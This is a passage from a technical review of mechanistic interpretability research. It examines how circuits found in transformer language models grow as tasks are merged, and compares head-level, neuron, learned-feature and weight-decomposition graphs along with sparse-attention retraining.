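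Both studies also use zero ablation, which can make circuits for a single task several times larger than patching does. Part of the long refinement may therefore restore contributions that are the same for every prompt. Mean ablation would have left these in place. The group left a test with mean ablation for later work because it is technically difficult in such a fine-grained graph.

One experiment used a milder form of ablation for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between three tokens as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search drops the edge from the third. Ordinarily, the other two weights stay the same and sum to only 0.8. The milder version rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.625 and 0.375. The results were consistent with the main ones, so the loss of total attention doesn't seem to explain why so many edges are needed.

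These percentages do not apply to the head-level graph, where an edge joins two components at all positions. The 163 attention edges in the 25-token example could belong to up to 163 different heads, or 16 per cent of the model's 1,024, and the 65 MLP edges could include all 32 MLP layers. A core of 0.1 per cent could therefore involve a large part of the head-level graph. The group suggests 0.1 per cent as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that can be basically faithful. In GPT-2 small's head-level graph, however, that would be only 32 edges, fewer than half of the 68 that ACDC kept for the greater-than task.

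Each subgraph also accounts for the prediction of just one token. The search starts again for the next token and may select different edges, so the model may use more edges over a page of text than the 0.1 per cent in the core for one prediction. But many of the selected edges came from the same components. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the 20 per cent of components selected most often supplied 80 per cent of the edges across all inputs. The selection spread more evenly over the model as the subgraphs grew.

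## Why does the graph fill up as it covers more behaviours?

A circuit covers one task, and Kervadec and colleagues' subgraphs cover one next-token prediction each. To describe a whole model, a researcher could find circuits for many tasks and merge them into a single graph. A short argument suggests that this graph will end up containing almost everything:

1. Training gives most components some use.
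2. A model has few components and very many behaviours. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, yet it can continue recipes, news reports, poems and computer code.
3. The merged graph includes a component if it matters to at least one behaviour.
4. Each new behaviour can therefore add components but never remove any, so the merged graph grows towards the full graph.

If merging circuits produced the full graph, a researcher would learn only that the model uses all its parts, because the architecture determines everything else in the graph.

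### How fast the graph fills

Some made-up numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose each circuit contains a random 10 per cent of the components. The chance that a given component is missing from all of n circuits is 0.9ⁿ, so

share covered = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Real circuits overlap more than random ones. At the mean index of 0.56 that Li and Subramani measured between tasks, two circuits of equal size share about seven tenths of their components. So suppose instead that the same 7 per cent of components are in every circuit, and that each circuit draws another 3 per cent at random from the remaining 93. Then

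share covered = 0.07 + 0.93 × [1 − (1 − 0.03/0.93)ⁿ]

| Number of circuits | Random circuits | Circuits with a shared core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 87% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.9% |

A shared core slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Growth would stop short of the full graph only if no task ever used some of the components. If half the components had no use, coverage could never exceed 50 per cent, however many tasks the researcher added.

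Smaller circuits also slow the growth. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits contained 30.9 per cent of the edges in Pythia-70m but only 2.8 per cent in Pythia-1.4b. If circuits were random, seven that each contained 30.9 per cent of the edges would together cover 92 per cent of them, but it would take about 90 circuits at 2.8 per cent each. A large model should therefore fill up more slowly, though it presumably also has more behaviours to cover.

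### What a full graph leaves out

A circuit amounts to a mask with one yes-or-no entry per edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a mask over them holds at most 32,491 bits, or about four kilobytes. The model itself has some 124 million weights (117 million was OpenAI's original figure). To specify which k edges a circuit keeps takes

bits = log₂(number of ways to choose k edges from 32,491)

| Edges kept | Bits |
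|---|---|
| 68 | about 700 |
| 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 16,246 (half) | about 32,500 |
| 32,423 (all but 68) | about 700 |
| 32,491 (all) | 0 |

A merged graph that lacks only 68 edges therefore holds no more information than the 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for the greater-than task, and the full graph holds none, because it leaves out no edges. Bits are a poor measure of insight, since a mask that keeps half the edges holds the most bits, yet nobody could read its diagram of 16,000 edges. But the number of bits in a mask does limit how much it can add to a description of the architecture.

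Merging circuits also discards the record of which task needs which edge. Twenty separate circuits hold this information in 649,820 yes-or-no entries. The merged graph records only whether any task needs each edge. A researcher can avoid this loss by keeping the circuits separate, but she will have circuits only for tasks that someone has studied.

### Merging circuits, mixing data and finding the smallest graph

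A graph that covers many tasks can mean different things. Suppose a model can do task A with either head 1 or head 2, and task B with either head 2 or head 3. Task C needs head 4 but makes up only one prompt in a thousand. Separate searches happen to find head 1 for A, head 3 for B and head 4 for C.

| Graph | How a researcher gets it | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Merge the three circuits | 1, 3, 4 |
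| Mixture circuit | Fit one circuit to all the prompts together, allowing 1 per cent errors | 2 |
| Smallest sufficient graph | Find the smallest set that can do every task | 2, 4 |

The argument that the graph fills up applies most directly to the union of circuits, which can grow even without new tasks. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran DiscoGP repeatedly on the indirect-object task, each circuit had less than 3.5 per cent of the edges. Together, the circuits contained 6,560 different edges, about a fifth of GPT-2 small's graph by the usual count. Only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. Some of a union's growth therefore comes from the search selecting different edges among redundant ones.

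Because of redundancy, the smallest graph that can do every task may be much smaller than the union of the individual tasks' circuits. This smallest graph can't shrink as tasks are added, because any graph that can do 21 tasks can also do the first 20. But nobody knows how close to the full graph it would get, since there are too many subgraphs to search.

A union of circuits isn't certain to work. When Mondorf and colleagues combined their reversing and swapping circuits, accuracy dropped. Part of the drop could come from their ablation, which gave units outside the combined circuit replacement values calculated for only one of the two tasks.

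A mixture circuit has a different weakness because an average loss can hide the failure of a rare behaviour. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on–off gate for each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, using Wikipedia articles. Their training objective adds about 0.0001 for each active head, plus a penalty only if the average loss rises above the original model's. If removing six heads raised the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average loss would rise by 0.0005. That is less than the 0.0006 reduction from switching the heads off, so the objective would favour removing them.

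The trained gates switched off 729 heads, or 61 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, improved from 10.08 to 9.16 on other Wikipedia text. But the model lost most of its memorised text. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data, the intact model could produce the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages. The pruned model could do so for only 473 of those, a fall of 91.5 per cent.

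When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro instead trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates switched off a different set of 558 heads. Accuracy on the test stayed at 61 per cent, and the model could still recite 1,133 passages. So which heads look unnecessary depends on the text used to choose them.

These results don't show that the removed heads specialise in memorised text. Removing 729 random heads cut the number of recited passages further, to 330, though it also raised perplexity to 147. Exact recitation may be easy to disrupt, since a single wrong token ends it. Even so, anyone who judged the pruned model by its perplexity alone would have missed the drop in recitation.

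### Do most heads have a use?

Pruning experiments are the main evidence against the claim that training gives most components some use. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. In the encoder, which reads the English sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in four of those cases quality improved. When they removed many heads together, they could take out 20 per cent of the heads in this model, and 40 per cent in BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

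Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of training. In the first two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and still keep at least 85 per cent of the original score. Training seems to have concentrated the work in some of the heads.

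These experiments show that a model can do a particular test without certain heads, but those heads may still be useful. Backup heads can hide the effect of removing one head at a time, and the effect also depends on what else the researcher removes. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned versions of BERT trained for nine language tasks, keeping at least 90 per cent of each version's performance. When they pruned only heads, 22 per cent of the heads remained, compared with 49 per cent when they also pruned MLP layers, which suggests that heads matter more when there are fewer MLP layers.

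Prasanna and colleagues then took the components that pruning had rejected, added some that it had kept to match the size of the successful subnetworks, and retrained them. These "bad" subnetworks averaged 0.67 on the nine tasks, about the same as the best of the older, non-transformer systems in the comparison. They conclude that most of BERT is potentially useful. But retraining can change what a component does, so this isn't evidence that the original model was using it.

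Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at whether the same heads are idle on every input. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, they tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was an output much smaller than the average for its layer. On average, they could set 12 per cent of heads to zero and keep accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. But they chose the heads separately for each input, so a head they removed for one question may have been active on the next.

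*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) gives a clear example from Llama 2-7B. Head 26 in layer 16 acts as an attention sink, a sign of inactivity, on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub code. *Information Flow Routes* likewise reports components in Llama 2 that are active only on code or on text in several languages. A researcher who tested such a head only on English prose would conclude that it was useless.

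The evidence therefore suggests that most heads have some use, but it doesn't establish that every head does. It would be hard to prove that a particular head has no use, since there is always another kind of text to test it on.

### How much use counts, and why nodes fill up first

The argument also depends on which components count as mattering. Almost every component adds something to the residual stream on every prompt, and so changes the output at least slightly. If any change counted, the graph would be almost full after one prompt. Researchers therefore set a threshold, but there may be no natural place for it. In BERT, Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads and MLP layers had low importance scores and could be pruned with about equal success. This helps explain why repeated runs on the same task kept different heads.

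A researcher could record each edge's average strength instead of only whether the edge is present. The graph would then be informative even with every edge present, because the strengths depend on training. But averages hide rare uses here too. An edge that changes the logit difference by 2 on one prompt in a thousand has the same average strength as one that changes it by 0.002 on every prompt.

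As a circuit grows, it also includes every node long before it includes every edge, because a single edge is enough to bring in a component. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with one edge from the embedding to each component and one from each component to the output includes every node with 312 edges, less than 1 per cent of the total.

In GPT-2 small, random circuits would cover the heads much faster than the edges. The manual indirect-object circuit has 26 of the 144 heads. If other tasks used random sets of that size, four circuits would cover 55 per cent of the heads and 24 would cover 99 per cent. About 330 random circuits the size of ACDC's greater-than circuit would be needed to cover half the edges. Franco and colleagues count 10,296 possible edges in the same model, so their average of 154 edges per indirect-object prompt is at most 1.5 per cent of the total. A list of heads and MLP layers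 may therefore stop being informative after a few dozen tasks, when the circuits still cover few of the edges between them.

### Measurements of coverage

No published study seems to have measured how the merged graph grows as tasks are added. The closest is *Causal Head Gating* (2025), in which Nam, Conklin and colleagues studied four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to improve performance on a task, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, interferes if its gate stays low despite the push towards 1, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the push both times.

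In a typical fit, 26 per cent of heads helped with grammar and 53 per cent with mathematics. The sets of helpful heads varied a good deal across fits with ten random seeds. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5 per cent of heads helped with grammar in at least one fit, but only 1.4 per cent did in all ten. For mathematics, 75 per cent helped in at least one fit and 25 per cent in all ten. Across the tasks, 84 per cent of heads either helped or hindered in at least one fit.

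A union can cover most of a model's heads, but much of that coverage comes from fitting the same task repeatedly. If each fit for grammar had picked 26 per cent of heads at random, ten fits would have covered about 95 per cent. They covered less, so the fits agree more than chance would predict. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. If so, the smallest sufficient graph could be much smaller than the union.

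Their work also shows that working out a task from examples in the prompt and following a written instruction for the same task rely partly on different heads, which a graph that includes the heads for both wouldn't show. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they trained gates to preserve the first ability while destroying the second, using five word tasks, and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98 to 92 per cent, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98 per cent to zero. The separation was less clean in the other direction. Gates trained to preserve accuracy with instructions still reduced it to 21 per cent.

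### The case against heads and layers as units

A full graph would be less of a problem if each node had one job that people could describe. The complete wiring diagram of a radio is useful because engineers know what a resistor or a capacitor does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks don't naturally divide into architectural components such as attention heads and MLP layers. Its 29 authors include Conmy, Nanda and Miller, who helped develop methods for finding circuits of heads.

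They divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They consider it naive to split the network into neurons, heads or layers. Single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and attention patterns can mislead people about what a head does. Some representations seem to span several layers, while experiments that edit single layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. An architectural part can therefore contain several mechanisms or only a piece of one.

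Sharkey and colleagues have stronger evidence for neurons than for heads. They cite one study for the claim that heads do several jobs, though Kissane and colleagues' survey of GPT-2 small also supports it. They also acknowledge that current alternatives lack solid theoretical foundations. Their argument gives reason to doubt that heads and layers are the right units, but it doesn't identify better ones.

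### Building circuits from reusable modules

Another response is to keep the components and look for groups of them that recur. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a vocabulary of "modular circuits", small subgraphs that each have a written description. If a new task's circuit contains a known module, a researcher can reuse its description. They want a vocabulary to meet five criteria:

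- consistency: a module does the same thing in different tasks;
- locality: its nodes are close together in the model and have similar functions;
- reusability: it appears in the circuits of many tasks;
- composability: when one module feeds another, their functions combine logically;
- globality: the vocabulary stays small, and so does the number of modules in each circuit.

The method, ModCirc, scores nodes with integrated gradients and keeps the top ten in each layer for each task. It finds the parts that two tasks' circuits share, then divides them into modules using a separate neural network trained with reinforcement learning. A language model writes the descriptions from the words that activate each module. Nodes can be single neurons as well as heads, so the graph is partly finer than one made of heads and whole MLP layers.

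He and colleagues built a vocabulary of modules from four medical tasks in an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on four others. Reusability, the average share of tasks whose circuits contain a module, was 0.32 to 0.37, against at most 0.21 for simpler ways of forming modules. Consistency was 0.26 to 0.40, about the same as for the simpler methods. The modules therefore recurred more often, but there was little sign that they kept the same function across tasks.

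Reusability also rises as circuits get larger. When He and colleagues increased the number of nodes kept per layer from 5 to 15, reusability rose from about 0.20 to 0.40. If they kept every node, every circuit would contain every module and reusability would be 1, so the score is meaningful only if the circuits stay small.

They also built a vocabulary for GPT-2 small from four ordinary language tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and used it on the indirect-object task. The modules included 23 of the 25 heads they count in the manual circuit. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many other heads the vocabulary includes, because a vocabulary of all 144 heads would include all 25. Some descriptions were also very general. A module with two name movers and an S-inhibition head was described as "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", which would fit many other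 heads.

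## Do smaller units give a more informative graph?

If heads and whole MLP layers do too many jobs for a graph of them to explain anything, researchers can use smaller nodes. They have tried single neurons, features learned by a separate network, and pieces of the weight matrices. Smaller nodes let researchers leave out far more of the model on any one prompt, but the full graph then has thousands or millions of nodes, compared with 158 in GPT-2 small's head-level graph.

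### How much of a retained layer a task needs

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, trained switches for both the usual components (whole layers and heads) and the individual numbers that heads and MLP layers compute. They used about 55,000 switches in GPT-2 small. The switches work like those in Edge Pruning. Switching off a head or layer also switches off everything inside it.

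The table shows what was left on three tasks. The last column follows from the shares of layers and neurons that they report.

| Task | Heads kept | MLP layers kept | Neurons kept within those MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 34 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 53% |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 of 144 | 3 of 12 | 36% |
| Greater-than | 9 of 144 | 6 of 12 | 18% |

On the greater-than task, more than four fifths of the neurons in the retained MLP layers were unnecessary, but a head-level circuit would include them all. EAP and Edge Pruning also kept all twelve MLP layers on every task.

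On indirect objects, the smaller circuit chose the right name 96 per cent of the time, but its KL divergence from the full model was 0.47, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Some of the discarded units must therefore affect the probabilities of other words. On greater-than, the two methods were about equally close to the full model.

The method took about six minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. It also ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a single GPU. But it produces a list of nodes without edges. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the switches don't show which of the remaining units exchange information.

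### Circuits of single neurons

Many researchers considered neurons a poor unit for circuits, partly because circuits built from them seemed too large. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reported that it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a small model's performance on subject–verb agreement. With learned features as the units, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of that performance.

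In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced much of this gap to what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had treated each number in the vector that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the output of each neuron's non-linear function, before the layer's output matrix mixes the neurons together. Suppose one neuron detects a plural subject and writes along the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A circuit of neurons needs one node for this, but a circuit of output numbers needs four, and could need thousands in a real model.

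In Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP shrank them further, until circuits of learned features were no smaller. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Neurons also require no extra network, and RelP needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this comparison.

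The edges were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and kept the strongest edges. For a single rule of grammar, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80 per cent faithfulness, three times as many as in GPT-2 small's full head-level graph.

They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, their procedure selected 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that favour naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one of the "capital" neurons made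 the model name the state instead of its capital.

This is more specific than anything we could learn from a whole MLP layer, because it separates finding the state from finding its capital. However, the account covers fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons, and a person chose which ones. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across examples of a task, so a circuit for one question may also be of little help in understanding the next.

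### Circuits of learned features

In a study by Marks and colleagues, human raters judged sparse autoencoder features significantly more interpretable than neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70m. The nodes in their graph are the features at each token position, plus error terms for the part of each activation that the features don't capture. They used gradients to score nodes and edges, and kept those that scored above a threshold.

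An error term is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, but removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits with fewer than 100 nodes could include such errors, so they are harder to interpret than one would expect from their size.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, which made the circuit small enough to label by hand. It processes sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", which call for "does" because the subject is "athlete", through two routes. One detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the start of the inserted clause to carry this information to the end of it. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it leaves most of the model's performance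 unexplained.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier trained to identify people's professions on data in which profession could be inferred from gender alone. They removed the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the task, and its accuracy on balanced data rose from 62 to 88 per cent. It would be hard to do the same with heads as nodes without also removing unrelated functions.

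### From features to attribution graphs

Features from ordinary autoencoders describe an MLP layer's input and output, but not how the layer computes the output from the input. The effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on thousands of non-linear neurons, so it varies between prompts. Transcoders avoid this problem by using a separate network with a few active features to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used transcoders to connect features in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, their circuits agreed closely with the circuit of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

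Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach into what they call attribution graphs. The procedure is:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP layer there and of every later MLP layer.
2. Put the transcoder in place of all the model's MLP layers, leaving the attention heads as they are. This is the replacement model.
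3. For one prompt, fix the attention weights and the layer normalisation's scaling factors at their values in the original model. Add error terms that correct the transcoder's mistakes, so that the output matches the original exactly.
4. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. The strength of an edge is the sending node's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.
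5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

If a feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 to another feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. The contributions from all incoming edges add up to the receiving feature's total input, so the graph accounts exactly for each feature's activity, given the error terms and the fixed attention.

Without those two aids, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million features) predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues used only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the features are correct, because the error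 terms guarantee it for any transcoder.

A better test is to change a feature and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. One layer after the changed feature, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less trustworthy than short ones.

Even short prompts can give graphs with millions of edges, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much pruning loses with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding error terms. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one of 27 nodes scored 0.58.

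A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error term. In one example, a graph with a completeness of 0.80 had a replacement score of 0.61. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports gains of 0.04 in replacement score and 0.008 in completeness over a per-layer version with the same number of active features.

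The features that remain after pruning can be informative. When Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the rough size of the sum while others work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The model combines the two results to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. A head-level circuit could show that MLP layers matter for addition, but it couldn't show that separate features compute the rough size and the last digit.

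Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for a 2-billion-parameter model with 2 million features, and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model with 5 million. Once trained, a transcoder can be used on any number of prompts.

### The missing account of attention

Because step 3 fixes the attention weights, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The attribution graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that an induction head found that token by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". A head-level graph can show this matching as an edge from a previous-token head to the induction head's key.

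The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. The neuron circuits don't show this either, because RelP also treats attention weights as constants. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes some of their graphs essentially useless.

An attention score depends on a query and a key, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature at each token. Ge and colleagues did this for text in which "WebM" appears twice. At the second "Web", an induction head attends to the earlier "M" largely because a feature for "Web" matches a feature for "the previous token was Web". However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Models trained to have sparse attention would make this analysis easier. In an example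 from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

### Why each prompt gets its own graph

A transcoder's features have fixed weights between them, apart from the connections that run through attention. A single graph of these weights for all prompts would connect almost every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together, because every feature reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to unrelated concepts.

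They tried to filter out the interference by adjusting each weight V for how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average(source activity × target activity) / average(target activity)

This formula gives a weight of zero to any pair of features that are never active together, and many more of the remaining connections made sense. But if one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so the formula deletes an inhibitory connection that matters. It also ignores connections through attention heads.

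Restricting the subject matter worked better. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on two-digit addition, most of the connections between them were interpretable across the whole set of problems. Two-digit addition alone involved 2,931 features in the 18-layer model.

Learned features can also be too specific to recur. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Merging the graphs for many prompts would therefore add new nodes even when the model was doing much the same thing.

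### Splitting the weights

Transcoders imitate the model's computation with a different network, which may not work in the same way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues instead split the model's own weight matrices into rank-one matrices, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, like a term in the singular value decomposition of a head's weights. The method finds the pieces by training. Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, they don't have to be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows. Together with a small remainder, they add up to the original matrix.

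A second network estimates each piece's causal importance at every token position, as a number g from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). To train this network, the researchers multiply every piece by a number between its g and 1, and penalise any change in the model's output. Essential pieces therefore stay at full strength, while unnecessary ones can be scaled down by any amount or removed.

The output should stay the same for every combination of these numbers. Suppose piece A raises a logit by 2 and piece B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces at once would wrongly count A and B among them. Removing only A lowers the logit by 2 and exposes the mistake. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones as well as ones that an optimiser, called the adversary, chooses to change the output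 the most.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Allowing the method more pieces didn't increase the number it used, whereas larger transcoders split their features further.

The important pieces alone don't fully reproduce the model. With only the pieces whose g was above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. With all the pieces and only the remainder missing, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 per cent.

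Many pieces of the attention matrices span several heads. In layer 1, one query piece and one key piece together make heads attend to recent tokens. Head 1.1 does this most strongly, but removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated that attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The same query piece, paired with a different key piece, makes most heads in the layer attend to earlier punctuation. The decomposition separates these two behaviours, which a head-level graph would show mixed together in several heads.

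### When a small graph is misleading

To draw a graph for one prediction, Braun and colleagues re-estimate the importance of each piece for that prediction alone. They did this for "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Only six pieces were left when they used no random or adversarial ablations, compared with 150 when they did. The table shows the probability of "her" under three tests.

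| What happens to the other pieces | Graph of 6 pieces | Graph of 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Each restored by a random amount | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Restored by the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph is easy to read. One route carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and another predicts a pronoun after that verb. The graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, so it scores better than the model on the usual measure of faithfulness. But the last row shows that the graph is missing much of the computation. According to Braun and colleagues, the six pieces can produce "her" but can't suppress other routes that favour different words.

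The adversary may be too strict a test, because it can combine fragments of unused pieces into states that the model never enters. Braun and colleagues themselves think that complete robustness is too much to require. In a second example, which doesn't rely only on the adversary, the model predicts the closing bracket ">" in the sequence "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When they removed the pieces that write the output of layer 1's attention at "v", the probability fell to 0.015, so the model depends on them. Yet when they removed the same pieces from the graph and tested it without the adversary, the probability stayed near 1, so this easier test misses pieces that the intact model depends on.

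Braun and colleagues believe this flaw is likely wherever researchers select a circuit with masks but no adversary, which they say includes a large fraction of published work on finding circuits. They tested only their own decomposition, so the size of the problem in head-level circuits is unknown. But Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their indirect-object circuit when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal did the most damage.

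### From single prompts to the whole model

With all three kinds of unit, only a small part of the model is in use at once:

| Node | Model | In use at once | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Llama 3.1 8B | 257 in the Dallas circuit | About 459,000 |
| Cross-layer feature | 18-layer model | 88 per token | 10 million |
| Rank-one piece | 67-million-parameter model | 205 per token | About 10,000 |

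The nodes accumulate over many inputs, just as heads do. Braun and colleagues repeated their analysis on "The prince lost his crown" and got a graph of 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. Together, the two graphs contain 215 different pieces, even though the sentences are almost identical. Over all text, the graph would include every piece in use, because a piece counts as in use only if it matters for some input.

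Even a full graph of these smaller units would be more informative than a full head-level graph, because training, not the architecture, determines the units and what each one responds to. Many of them also have a description that people can check. The graph's size would be a problem, though, because ten million transcoder features have more than 40 trillion possible connections, compared with 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small's head-level graph.

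None of these methods has produced a graph of a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as valid only locally, and their graph for addition is the closest they come to a general one. In principle, parameter decomposition has an advantage because merging the graphs for two prompts should give one that works on both, provided the unimportant pieces are harmless in any combination. Merging circuits of heads doesn't guarantee this. In practice, the decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the adversary's search but failed badly after 160, and Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness merging would require. Their edges are also estimates of influence on a single prompt, so even a merged graph couldn't compute the model's output without the model itself.

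## Can training keep the graph sparse?

Ordinary training does not discourage a model from spreading one task over many components or giving one component many tasks, so researchers have tried adding a penalty or constraint that does. This could shrink the circuit for a single task or make the whole model's graph sparse. Most of the evidence so far concerns single tasks.

### Penalising attention between tokens

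*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes a way to retrain an existing model so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. The softmax function never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every head always passes at least a little information from every earlier position. The researchers add a gate g to each pair of positions:

head output at position i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ V O), where gᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

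Here q and k are the head's usual query and key, so the gates need no new weights and the original model's weights still fit. Training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

The pressure to close gates grows while the loss is below τ and eases while the loss is above it.

The researchers set τ slightly above the original loss. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 small and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 2 and 4 per cent. Only 0.22 per cent of the gates in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo stayed open. On a single GPU, the retraining took one week for GPT-2 and two for OLMo.

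The researchers ranked heads and edges by patching, then looked for the smallest number that preserved 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, depending on the task. For the indirect-object task, the researchers also drew the head-to-head edges that together account for 90 per cent of the total attribution score. The graph for the sparse GPT-2 was much simpler than the graph for the original. These results are the most direct evidence that training can shrink circuits at the level of heads, although a high share of the attribution score doesn't show that those edges can do the task alone.

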